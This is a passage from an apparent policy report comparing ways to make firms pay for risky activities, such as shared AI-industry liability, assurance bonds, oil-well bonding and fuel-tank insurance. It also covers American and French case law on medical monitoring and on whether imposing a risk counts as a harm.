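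Suppose an industry has five companies worth $100 billion each, and one of them runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. At present it can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm. Under Friedman's rule, the five together would pay up to $500 billion, so the industry's expected liability would be half the expected harm. Each of the other four would bear $10 million a year of the risk, and would gain $5 million a year if it persuaded the first company to halve it. That isn't much to companies of this size. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, each would gain $500 million a year, and they would probably watch the first company closely.

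All five companies would be bankrupt after the accident. Friedman worries about bankrupting even one, since the company at fault might be best placed to prevent further harm, or its staff and technology might end up with somebody less scrupulous. The other companies could instead start paying before the company at fault runs out of money, perhaps as a loan that it must repay. Payments would also come due when investors had lost confidence in AI, so the companies might be worth much less than $100 billion.

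Friedman's main version is better than Price-Anderson in one respect. The company at fault would lose everything before anyone else paid, so sharing the remaining cost wouldn't reduce its own liability. Friedman adds that if companies did start taking more risks, their rivals would have more reason to stop them. But the rivals would also need a way to do so. Insurers had the same reason to stop each other, yet the guaranty funds that Friedman uses as a model seem to have increased risk-taking.

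The formula would give companies a reason to do less, as the fee on computing power in Trout's earlier proposal would, but little reason to do the same work more carefully. A company that spent heavily on keeping criminals from stealing its models would owe as much as a similar company that didn't. If the formula used figures from after the accident, companies could also cut their share as home insurers do, so it should use figures from before the accident, as the FDIC did.

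The table sets the AI industry beside the two where there is evidence about policing.

| | Reactor owners | Property insurers | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members? | Yes | No | Yes, but some are abroad |
| Can members see each other's conduct? | Yes, through INPO's inspections | Partly, from published accounts | Very little |
| Can they expel a member? | Yes, in effect, through the insurer | No | No |

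The small number of companies is the most promising part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. But an American law might not reach a foreign developer, and American rivals would have no more power over that developer than they do now.

AI companies would find it much harder to see what the others do. In 1979 most American electric utilities had their own territories and didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by letting outsiders into their plants. AI companies compete directly, and inspectors would see trade secrets that rivals want. Friedman would exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, which would remove one obstacle but wouldn't protect those secrets. The companies do have a joint safety organization, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it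 has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

Friedman also hopes the companies would develop and share tools for keeping AI systems under control, since each would benefit if its rivals' systems became safer. They could do this even if they couldn't inspect each other, because a company can give away a tool without seeing how others use it. Such sharing may be the most realistic benefit of the proposal.

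Shared liability would also give the other companies a financial reason to help the defendant argue that its system wasn't the cause, because, as Friedman says, the rule has no effect unless a court first finds somebody liable. Reactor owners might do the same if the law didn't make them give up most of their defenses after a severe accident. An AI law would probably need a similar provision.

Trout doubts that shared liability would be enough to make the companies cooperate, and prefers the insurance requirement described earlier, ideally met through a mutual. Trout and colleagues would combine a mutual with other cover, possibly including catastrophe bonds and shared liability, and a government guarantee for the largest losses. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, which could profit from such a system. But the nuclear example supports their case for requiring insurance, since INPO's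 threat to expel a member is serious only because the NRC requires it. Friedman says AI companies might form a mutual voluntarily, as large law firms have. A voluntary mutual could refuse to insure a reckless company, but that company could keep training and selling its models without insurance.

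## Bonds and proof of funds required in advance

A firm that posts an assurance bond hands over money before starting a dangerous activity and gets it back if no harm follows, whereas a retrospective assessment collects money after an accident from whichever firms are left. Governments more often use a weaker version of the bond, the financial responsibility requirement, which makes a firm prove by insurance, a bond or its own assets that it could pay a stated sum. For both bonds and financial responsibility requirements, the government needs to estimate only what an accident would cost, not how likely it is.

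### Depositing the worst case

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes that a firm deposit enough money in advance to cover the worst plausible damage from its activity, as estimated by the regulator. The deposit earns interest, and the regulator returns it as the firm shows that the damage has not happened or that the worst case is smaller than estimated. If damage does happen, the deposit pays for it. Normally a regulator or a victim has to show that an activity is dangerous before the firm pays anything, but under a bond the firm bears the cost until it shows that the activity is safer than the regulator assumed.

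Suppose a firm must deposit $100 million to cover the worst case. If it borrows at 8 percent and the account pays 4 percent, the deposit costs it $4 million a year. It could also lose the whole deposit. The table compares the firm's total expected cost with a charge equal to expected harm.

| Yearly chance of the $100 million harm | Expected-harm charge | Expected yearly cost of the bond |
|---|---|---|
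| 1 in 10 | $10 million | $14 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $4.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $4.01 million |

Cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 saves the firm $900,000 a year under either rule. So the bond gives the firm the right incentive to take care and, like ordinary liability, lets it judge its own risk. But the firm pays the $4 million even if the activity is almost perfectly safe. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the bond costs about 40 times the expected harm. It would close a business that earned $3 million a year and did $100,000 of expected harm.

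In principle, borrowing the money should cost less. A lender with first claim on the deposit gets it back unless there is an accident, so it should charge only slightly more interest than the account pays. The 4-point gap mostly reflects lenders' doubts about the firm. A surety company, which guarantees the payment for a yearly fee, might charge less. But someone would again have to estimate a probability, because the surety needs to judge how likely it is to pay.

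The proposal suits new activities best. Perrings, in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research*, considers activities without precedent, for which nobody can construct a probability distribution. Research done in advance is the only source of information about their effects, and a bond gives the firm a reason to pay for it. If a $5 million study showed that the worst case was $40 million instead of $100 million, the firm would save $2.4 million a year and recover the cost of the study in just over two years. The firm would also have a reason to fund only studies it expected to be reassuring, so the regulator would need its own experts to check them.

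### Cash, disputes and temptation

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) uses research on bonds that workers post, and forfeit if their employer catches them shirking, to look for weaknesses in environmental bonds. It focuses on liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions.

Liquidity is the most obvious problem. A firm with $30 million could easily pay a charge of $100,000 a year, but it probably couldn't borrow $100 million to leave in an account.

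Whoever holds the money can face moral hazard. An employer who keeps forfeited bonds gains by accusing honest workers of shirking. A regulator with a tight budget would similarly gain by finding damage or delaying a refund. An independent trustee could hold the deposit instead, and the law could require that forfeited money go only to repairs and victims.

Disputes over when to return the money are harder to avoid. A mining company can test the streams below its mine, but with farm runoff, the example Shogren and colleagues use, a farmer can't easily show that fertilizer in a river came from other farms. When the risk is a rare accident, a firm can hardly prove its plant is safe by waiting, because even a dangerous plant will probably run for decades without an accident, so the owner might not get its deposit back until the plant closes.

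There is little direct evidence on the full scheme. Cornwell and Costanza (1994) tested it in a computer game that simulated a firm, but a game can't reproduce the difficulty of raising the money.

### Proof of funds in American law

American law mostly uses narrower versions of these requirements. Coal companies must post a bond before they mine, large enough for the regulator to restore the land if they don't, and they get it back in stages as they refill and replant the site. Some states let large coal companies simply promise to pay. Three of them, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding. Tankers need a Coast Guard certificate showing that the owner can pay for a spill up to the legal liability limit, usually through a guarantor. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers some of the costs above that limit.

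The 1980 Superfund law also required the EPA to demand proof of funds from industries that handle hazardous substances. The agency proposed a rule for hardrock mines, which produce metals such as gold and copper, but decided in a notice published in February 2018 not to adopt it. The EPA argued that modern mining practices and existing state and federal rules had made the risk to taxpayers small. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2019. But the existing rules mostly secure funds for the planned restoration of a site, so they offer less protection against an unplanned release of hazardous substances.

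Boyd, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed American rules requiring bonds or proof of funds and concluded that they significantly improve cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, though they could be better designed. Their most common defect is that the required sums are too low.

### Why the required sums fall short

An oil company has to plug its wells and restore the land when production ends. For more than sixty years, a company could drill on federal land with a bond of $10,000 for one lease or $25,000 for all its leases in a state, although the right bond should be easy to set because the cleanup cost is certain, unlike the cost of an accident. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages these leases, raised the minimums to $150,000 and $500,000 (Bureau of Land Management, 2026).

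The table's estimates come from *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet by Taxpayers for Common Sense, an advocacy group that supports the higher minimums. The estimates assume an average cleanup cost of $71,000 per well, which is the government's figure.

| | Bond for one lease | Bond for a whole state |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum before 2024, and proposed again in 2026 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
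| Minimum since 2024 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Cleanup cost of the wells under the median bond | $71,000 | $497,000 |
| Cleanup cost of the wells under the average bond | $994,000 | $4,686,000 |

The current minimum bonds are enough for the typical company, but they cover only about a tenth of the cost of cleaning up the wells under the average statewide bond. The average is so low because a few companies have very many wells.

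The shortfall arose partly because nobody adjusted the old minimums for inflation. The $10,000 set in 1960 would be about $109,000 in 2025 dollars, enough to clean up one average well. Companies have also drilled deeper over time, which makes wells more expensive to plug. The minimum ignores the number of wells too, so a company with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as one with ten. Officials could ask for more but usually didn't, and 82 percent of federal bonds were at the minimum. Politics probably contributes, since today's drillers would pay for higher bonds and the cost of low ones falls on future taxpayers.

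A bond that is too small may not change what a failing company does. Suppose a company owns nothing but 20 old wells, which would cost $1.42 million to clean up. It saves about $1.4 million by walking away if its bond is $25,000, and still saves $920,000 if its bond is $500,000. A company that wants to keep drilling has more reason to clean up, because the bureau can refuse it new leases.

In June 2026 the bureau proposed going back to the old minimums. It argues that high bonds tie up capital, and that many small companies can't get them at reasonable rates because sureties demand collateral and high premiums. The bureau concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up, but it expects to prevent this by reviewing each bond at least every five years and raising the amount for risky companies. It has improved these reviews since 2024, so the 82 percent figure may be too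 pessimistic. But the bureau had the same power to raise bonds for decades and seldom used it.

Taxpayers for Common Sense says the change could expose taxpayers to $6.2 billion in cleanup costs. That figure assumes no company cleans up any of its wells, so the actual bill would be much smaller. The comment period closed on August 24. The Bureau of Land Management does not appear to have issued a final rule as of early October 2026, so the 2024 minimums still apply. Companies with older lease bonds have until June 2027 to meet them, and the bureau moved in late 2025 to give statewide bonds the same deadline.

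New Mexico raised its minimum bond on state land in September 2026 from between $10,000 and $25,000 to $150,000, according to KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026). Plugging one abandoned well there tends to cost at least $100,000, so the new minimum may cover little more than a single well. Industry groups say the land office has no authority to make the change. The office expected them to sue, so it asked a court to confirm its authority first.

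### What Texas drillers did when they had to be insured

The Texas insurance rule for oil and gas drillers, mentioned in the first section, dates from a 2001 law. Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their operating licenses. Because renewals fell in different months, Boomhower could compare drillers that already faced the rule with similar ones that didn't yet.

An early draft of the study estimated that about 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately. Most of them were small, and they were more likely than other firms to have poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average. Pollution outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply. The published version adds that the rule reduced high-cost production, which may have cost society more than it was worth. So the rule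 seems to have removed some wells that were profitable only because their owners could leave the damage to others.

These effects are surprisingly large for such small bonds. Texas requires $25,000 from a company with up to ten wells, $50,000 from one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 from one with 100 or more. A company with ten wells therefore posts $2,500 per well, and one with a thousand posts $250. The effects are probably large because drillers with bad records or weak finances had to pay high premiums or put up collateral, or couldn't find a guarantor at all. Even a bond too small to pay for cleanup can screen out the worst firms if a private company has to risk its own money to guarantee each driller.

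But the bonds didn't solve the compensation problem. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year around the start of the pandemic, and that a wave of abandoned wells followed.

### Fuel tanks under flat fees and private insurance

The Texas study compares drillers with and without mandatory cover, and evidence from gas stations helps show how to price that cover. In 1988 the EPA began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Many owners couldn't find affordable insurance, so Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and many other states set up funds that paid for cleanup. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and gasoline taxes paid for the rest.

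By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference between the states to test whether risk-based prices prevent leaks.

Private premiums depended heavily on the tank. At one large insurer in 2004, a new double-walled tank cost as little as $185 a year to insure, and a single-walled tank more than 35 years old cost $1,850. A leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved more than $5,300 in premiums, in today's money, but cost only about $3,000 more to buy. An owner covered by a state fund would not have received those savings.

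| | Sites with a leak per 100 a year, 1990–94 | Sites with a leak per 100 a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because owners had to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. This assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have dropped by as many percentage points as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate might instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's. In that case, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, saved roughly $250 million, and left Michigan's leak rate about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been.

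The share of sites still in use fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois between 1990 and 2003, so the improvement didn't come from closing more stations. Leaks also fell faster at Michigan's active sites, which suggests that owners there replaced bad tanks sooner or closed the sites most likely to leak.

Owners might also have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, as some employers hide injuries. This is less likely with tanks, because regulators inspect the ground when an owner removes one, buyers normally test a site before purchase, and an owner who fails to report a suspected leak can owe $11,000 a day. An insurer can also cancel the cover of an owner who concealed a leak. A more serious weakness is that the study compares only three states, so something else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could explain part of the difference. Owners may also have hurried to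 report old leaks while the state was still paying, but Michigan's rate was above Illinois's in every year from 1990 to 1995, so a last-minute rush can't explain most of the gap.

Insurance has the clearest advantage over other rules when firms are small. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) points out that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and may ignore orders to reduce their risk. Insurance was also a cheap way for tank owners to prove they could pay for a cleanup. An average leak cost $125,000 to clean up, so the required $1 million of cover was eight times the typical loss, whereas well bonds usually cover only a fraction of the typical loss. Owners could afford this much cover because an insurer spreads the cost over thousands of tanks, while each firm has to fund its own bond.

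### Harm larger than any bond

The plant in the first section had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $10 billion of harm, and its owner had $100 million. At the same 4-point spread, a $10 billion bond would cost $400 million a year to finance, while the expected harm is $10 million a year. No lender would provide the money, so requiring the bond would amount to banning the plant. The requirement would also effectively ban a plant a thousand times safer, because its worst case would be just as bad.

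A smaller bond doesn't help much either. If the owner deposited its entire $100 million, its expected loss from an accident would still be $100,000 a year, the same as under ordinary liability, so it would have no more reason to be careful. The deposit would only ensure that the money was still there when victims needed it. Insurance can raise the limit on what victims can collect, as it does for reactors, but insurers also offer far less than $10 billion in coverage.

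A regulator could instead make the firm forfeit a bond for careless conduct, even if no accident has occurred. In the research that Shogren and colleagues drew on, workers lose their bonds for shirking even if it does no damage. Suppose the owner deposits $10 million and loses it if inspectors find that the firm has skipped the $1 million precaution described in the first section. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of noticing each year, skipping the precaution costs the owner $2 million a year on average, so the owner takes the precaution. Financing the deposit costs $400,000 a year, which a firm of that size can afford.

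Under this arrangement, the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring, and inspectors have to be able to see whether the firm has taken them, but nobody has to know the chance of an accident. A $10 million fine would work just as well on a firm that could pay it. The bond works better on a firm close to bankruptcy, which could ignore a fine but has already handed over the deposit.

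## Suing over exposure, fear and medical monitoring

If a firm didn't post a bond before starting a hazardous activity, the people it exposes can sometimes make it pay before they fall ill, by suing over the exposure. This matters most for diseases that take decades to appear, because the firm may be gone by then. But people can sue this way only after something harmful has escaped. The neighbors of a plant with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of exploding generally can't claim damages for that chance, although the punitive damages Weil proposes would charge for it after a smaller accident.

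### Four claims by people who aren't ill

A person who has breathed or drunk something dangerous might sue for the increased risk of disease, for the disease itself if it is likely enough to develop, for the fear of it, or for the cost of medical tests. American courts treat these claims very differently.

Most courts reject claims for increased risk. The leading case, *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), involved a New Jersey town whose landfill had polluted the well water of 339 residents. Their expert said they were more likely to get cancer but couldn't say by how much. The state's supreme court refused to award damages for an unquantified risk because a jury could only have guessed at the amount. The court was also applying a statute that limits what people can recover from public bodies. But it let the residents recover the cost of medical tests and said they could sue again if they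 became ill.

Courts award damages in advance for a disease that will probably develop, which usually means a chance above 50 percent. In *Mauro v. Raymark Industries* (1989), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied that test to a man whose chest showed changes from asbestos. He could recover for distress and checkups but not for the risk of cancer, because he hadn't shown that cancer was probable. A plaintiff can therefore lose all advance damages for a disease because its probability is 49 percent rather than 51.

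California's supreme court set almost the same threshold for fear in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber* (1993). Firestone had sent toxic waste to a landfill that didn't allow it, and chemicals reached the wells of four neighbors. The court held that people without a physical injury can normally recover for fear of cancer only if reliable medical or scientific opinion shows that the exposure will more likely than not give them cancer. It reasoned that nearly everyone has some contact with carcinogens, so a lower threshold could allow an enormous number of claims and use up money that cancer patients would need. The court relaxed the threshold for companies that act with malice, fraud or oppression. Against other companies, someone whose exposure adds a 1 percent risk of cancer normally recovers nothing for fear, even if the fear is reasonable.

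French courts are more generous to workers. In 2010 the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and employment cases, awarded damages for anxiety to people who had worked at places on an official list of asbestos sites, because they lived with constant worry about falling ill. In 2019 it allowed other workers to claim, first for exposure to asbestos and then for exposure to any toxic substance. These workers must prove the exposure, a high risk of serious disease and their own anxiety, and an employer can avoid liability by showing that it took the necessary precautions. In 2021 an appeal court awarded €10,000 each to 727 former coal miners from Lorraine. The state had to pay because the state-owned mining company no longer existed.

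The claim for medical tests, known as medical monitoring, has divided American courts the most. A federal appeals court explained the idea in 1984 using the example of a man knocked down by a careless motorcyclist. The hospital tests his head and finds nothing wrong, but it seems fair for the motorcyclist to pay for the tests.

In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the claim of a railroad pipefitter who had worked with asbestos for about an hour a day over three years. His experts estimated his added risk of death at 1 to 5 percent, and he sought $950 a year for 36 years of checkups. The justices rejected the monitoring claim 7–2, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amici Curiae Brief of Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) notes. *The Restatement (Third) of Torts Proposes Abandoning Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement* (Schwartz and Appel, 2024)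 summarizes the reasons. Tens of millions of people might qualify for some kind of monitoring, and their claims could drain money from people with serious injuries. Doctors disagree about which tests someone needs beyond the usual ones, and many people's health plans already pay for them. At the $34,200 the pipefitter sought, checkups for ten million people would cost $342 billion.

Schwartz and Appel are defense lawyers, and the ruling is narrower than their account suggests. It covers only the federal law on injured railroad workers, and it rejected only an ordinary claim for a lump sum. The majority noted that some state courts had limited such awards, for example by having a court-supervised fund pay for the tests.

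West Virginia's supreme court, by contrast, let plaintiffs without symptoms sue for medical monitoring in *Bower v. Westinghouse* (1999), a case about a pile of waste from making light bulbs. The court treated their need for tests as an injury in itself. A plaintiff there must prove that the defendant's wrongdoing caused significant exposure to a hazardous substance, and that the exposure increased the risk of serious disease. The risk must also make it reasonable to have tests that other people don't need, and the tests must be able to detect the disease early. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the disease is likely, or even that doctors can treat it.

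### What each claim costs the firm

Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 people, and each now has an extra 1 percent chance of a disease that does $1 million of harm. About 100 of them will get the disease because of the factory, so full damages would eventually total $100 million. If each of the 10,000 received $10,000 now, the total would be the same, and the bill would arrive while the firm was solvent. (If the illnesses were 20 years away and money earned 3 percent a year, the equivalent award today would be about $5,500. The figures below ignore interest.)

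If the victims have to wait until they fall ill, the firm will probably pay much less. With an even chance of closing before then, it expects to pay only $50 million. It may pay nothing if the disease has other causes. Suppose 3 percent of people would get the disease without the factory. Then 400 of the 10,000 will fall ill, and the factory will have caused only a quarter of the cases. Every patient would fail the usual test, which requires showing that the factory more likely than not caused the illness.

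The table compares the claims at three levels of extra risk, assuming that the firm survives and the 3 percent background rate applies.

| | Extra risk of 0.1% | Extra risk of 1% | Extra risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm the factory causes | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Damages after illness, under the usual test | 0 | 0 | $1.3 billion |
| Award for the risk, paid now | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
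| Fear of cancer, under *Potter* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring at $300 a year for 20 years | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |

Only the award for the risk equals the harm in every column. Under the usual test, defendants pay too little for small risks and too much for large ones. At 10 percent, all 1,300 patients win, including 300 who would have become ill anyway.

The cost of monitoring depends on the price of the tests and the number of people tested, much as the oil tax depends on the number of barrels. If the factory switched to a less toxic chemical that cut the extra risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, it would save $50 million in awards for risk but nothing in monitoring, as long as doctors still recommended the tests. Preventing the release would save the whole $60 million, so monitoring still gives the firm a reason to avoid accidents. The flat French awards have a similar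 defect, because a miner with twice the risk received the same €10,000.

The benefit to patients also has to justify the cost of monitoring. At an extra risk of 1 percent, $60 million of tests is justified only if early treatment prevents at least 60 percent of the $100 million of harm. At 0.1 percent, the tests cost six times as much as all the harm they could prevent, so a court should refuse to order them. Courts can therefore use monitoring awards to charge for some exposures, but not as a substitute for a charge on small risks to many people.

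### Windfalls, the sick and small risks

In the 1980s, two law professors proposed awards in proportion to risk. David Rosenberg, in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), would make a firm pay patients according to the probability that it caused their disease. In the example, 400 patients would receive $250,000 each, again a total of $100 million. He also suggested that courts could act at the time of exposure. Glen Robinson, in *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk* (1985), argued that a firm should be liable for the risk it creates, whether or not anyone has become ill.

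Critics object that such awards give money to people who will never need it. If all 10,000 people get $10,000 each, the firm has the right incentive, but $99 million goes to the 9,900 people the factory doesn't make ill. Its 100 victims share $1 million, which is 1 percent of the $100 million they lose. Rosenberg proposed putting the money into insurance against the disease instead. A fund of $100 million could pay $250,000 to each of the 400 people who became ill, and nobody would have to work out which 100 the factory had harmed.

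Cash for monitoring creates a smaller windfall, since healthy people may spend it on something else. Schwartz and Appel cite cases in which plaintiffs did. A court-run fund that pays only for tests people have prevents this, but it also lowers the charge on the firm. If 40 percent of the 10,000 people turned up for testing, the firm would pay $24 million instead of $60 million.

The objection that healthy plaintiffs take money from the sick is stronger when the firm can't pay every claim in full. Suppose it has $100 million and 50 people are already ill, with losses of $1 million each. If 10,000 others also claim $10,000 each, the claims total $150 million, and a court that divided the money in proportion would pay the sick 67 cents on the dollar. New York's highest court cited this concern for the sick in 2013 when it refused medical monitoring to smokers. But if courts refuse the healthy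 plaintiffs' claims, the firm may spend the $50 million left after paying the sick, or pay it to shareholders, before more people fall ill. Courts could instead pay the sick first and hold the rest in a fund for later cases.

Schwartz and Appel describe another remedy, which was considered for a proposed national rule on monitoring. A court could excuse a firm from paying for monitoring if it had exposed so many people that monitoring them all would endanger payments to those who later became ill. This would protect money for the sick, but a firm could escape the charge by exposing more people.

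Small risks are also hard to prove. In the example, the 3 percent background rate produces about 300 cases among 10,000 people, and chance alone would usually move that number by about 17 either way. An added risk of 1 percent would produce an obvious 100 extra cases, but a risk of 0.1 percent would produce only ten, which would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Because these counts become available only after people have fallen ill, a court that makes awards at the time of exposure has to rely on studies of other groups, often workers or animals with much higher doses. The bill is $10 million if the court puts the risk at 0.1 percent and $100 million if it puts it at 1 percent.

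The difficulty of proving the size of a risk helps explain why the *Ayers* residents won the cost of medical tests but not damages for the risk itself. A doctor can reasonably recommend a yearly checkup without knowing whether the risk is 1 percent or 3 percent.

A firm could also pay twice for the same harm. If people each collected $10,000 for the risk and the 100 victims later sued successfully for the full $1 million, the factory would owe $200 million. To prevent this, either the later award would have to be smaller or the first payment would have to settle the claim. Settling early would leave anyone who later became ill with only $10,000, which is another reason to prefer insurance.

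### Where American law stands

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes Restatements, summaries of the common law that courts often follow. In 2024, its members approved a draft containing a rule on medical monitoring after a motion to replace the rule failed (American Law Institute, *Actions Taken at the Annual Meeting*, 2024). On May 19, 2025, they approved a new volume on torts that includes medical monitoring (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2025). Approved drafts are the institute's official position until it publishes the final text.

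The rule allows people to recover the cost of monitoring without a present injury. The 2023 version, which the Federalist Society's *ALI to Vote on No-Injury Medical Monitoring Proposal* reprints, sets these conditions:

- The defendant exposed the person to a significantly increased risk of serious bodily harm.
- The defendant acted wrongfully, and this caused the need for monitoring.
- Monitoring makes earlier detection and treatment both possible and beneficial.
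- The tests differ from those that doctors would normally recommend.
- The tests are reasonably necessary under accepted medical practice.

The 2024 draft refers to the risk of "a particular" serious harm. Schwartz and Appel thought the revisions tightened the wording without changing the substance. The rule is stricter than *Bower* because it requires a useful treatment, but broader because the harm doesn't have to come from a toxic substance. One illustration in the 2023 draft is a chemical that raises a person's cancer risk from 0.8 to 2 percent, which is more than enough to put the claim before a jury.

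The two sides count the states differently.

| Who counted | States that allow monitoring without a present injury | States that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The institute, in its 2024 draft | 16, plus the District of Columbia | 19 |
| Two members who opposed the rule, in 2023 | 14, in some form | 28 |

The institute classified the remaining 15 states as unclear or divided. Its count differs from the opponents' partly because of Massachusetts, Minnesota and New York. The institute counted them as allowing claims when a plaintiff can show cellular or other changes too slight to cause symptoms, while the opponents counted them as rejecting claims by uninjured people. Both labels are defensible. Some of the opponents' evidence is also weak, because the Chamber's brief relies on federal trial judges' rulings for states such as Arkansas, Iowa, North Dakota and Oklahoma, and those judges can't settle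 state law.

On either count, more states reject these claims than allow them. The institute's first draft said that a slim majority of courts accepted them, but later drafts dropped this. Most state high courts to rule on the question since *Buckley* have also rejected them, including those of Illinois in 2020 and New Hampshire and Delaware in 2023. Louisiana's legislature overrode a 1998 court decision that had allowed monitoring, while Vermont's in 2022 became the first to authorize it by statute, according to *Bridging the Gap*.

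In 1991, a federal judge predicted that Colorado's supreme court would probably recognize medical monitoring claims. On October 30, 2025, however, the Colorado Court of Appeals rejected one in *Smith v. Terumo BCT*, a case over chemical emissions from a factory. According to the law firm Dechert, the court considered an increased risk only a hypothetical future injury. It also found that absorbing a chemical isn't bodily harm without a change in the body's structure or function, and that the cost of testing doesn't count as a loss on its own. The state supreme court could still disagree.

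In 2026 Georgia's supreme court mostly declined to settle whether state law allows a medical monitoring fund without a present physical injury. The case began with a September 2024 fire at Bio-Lab's pool chemical plant in Conyers, which released a toxic plume. Officials told more than 17,000 people to evacuate. Residents and businesses sued Bio-Lab, its parent companies and their controlling shareholder, and asked for a monitoring fund. They say the site also had large fires in 2004, 2016 and 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *In re Bio-Lab Class Actions* (2025). Their class action leaves out personal injury claims, so a federal judge asked the state court whether Georgia law allowed the fund.

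In *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al*, Justice Bethel (2026) answered for a unanimous court on August 18 that plaintiffs must first show an injury the law recognizes. The injury needn't be physical, and invading someone's property counts. Plaintiffs must then meet the usual conditions for a court order of this kind. The harm they fear must be imminent, and ordinary damages must be inadequate. The court left the federal judge to apply these tests and decide what form any order should take.

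The residents may pass the first test, because they say smoke and debris settled on their land. The second looks harder, since a cancer that might appear in twenty years is difficult to call imminent. A company can also argue that money for medical testing would be an adequate remedy. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) advises defendants to challenge both the injury and the need for such an order.

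The Restatement rule doesn't bind any court, and the Georgia opinion cites its draft only for definitions. It also can't change federal statutes. Bexis (2023) lists federal appeals court rulings that denied monitoring under the Price-Anderson Act to people without a physical injury, including one that held DNA damage and cell death weren't enough. After a reactor accident, people exposed to radiation might therefore get nothing for monitoring from the industry's $16.3 billion pool until they became ill. Bexis also cites a ruling that people can't recover the cost of private health monitoring under the Superfund law.

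### Is a risk itself a harm?

The Illinois court dismissed a claim over lead in Chicago's water lines, saying that "an increased risk of harm is not an injury." Philosophers disagree about whether that is true.

Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing people to a risk harms them. They have an interest in avoiding the risk as well as the injury it might lead to, so a woman who is given a 1 percent chance of cancer is immediately worse off, even if she never develops it. Most people would pay to avoid such a chance, which seems to support this view.

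Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995), denies that risk is a harm in itself. A probability often describes how frequently something happens in a group, and belonging to the group needn't make a particular member worse off. People's genes and the dose they received may already determine which 100 of the 10,000 residents near the factory will fall ill. In that case, each resident is given a 1 percent risk only because nobody knows who the 100 are, and the other 9,900 have lost nothing except peace of mind. People would still pay to avoid the exposure, but only because they don't know which group they are in.

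John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by narrowing their safe options, which limits their control over their lives whether or not they are ever hurt. Someone who sets a trap on a path, for example, takes away a safe route even from a walker who happens to go another way. This account fits part of *Ayers* well, since the court upheld about $5.4 million for the disruption of residents' lives during roughly twenty months without running water. It fits less well when people learn of an exposure long after it has ended and had no choice to make in the meantime.

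If Finkelstein is right, the $10,000 awards aren't windfalls, because the factory harmed all 10,000 people. But the 100 who fall ill would have suffered two harms, and charging for both would cost the factory $200 million. This looks like double counting, because someone certain to get the disease would collect $1 million for the risk and another $1 million for the illness. It makes more sense to treat the award for risk as an advance on the damages for illness.

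If Perry is right, the 9,900 have no claim to compensation, but a government could still charge the factory for the expected harm, because a tax doesn't require proof that the taxpayer has already hurt anybody. Rosenberg's fund also fits Perry's view better than giving everyone cash, because it pays only people who become ill.

A lawsuit, unlike a tax, needs a plaintiff whom the defendant has wronged. The Georgia opinion distinguishes a legal injury, which is the violation of a right, from the damage it causes. A landowner, for example, can sue a trespasser who did no damage. If people had a right not to have risks imposed on them, as Oberdiek's account suggests, they could sue on the same basis without proving that risk is a harm. But courts usually award only nominal damages, often a dollar, when the violation of a right causes no loss. To deter a company, they would still have to base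 the award on the size of the risk.

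## Whether paying a fee makes a risk legitimate

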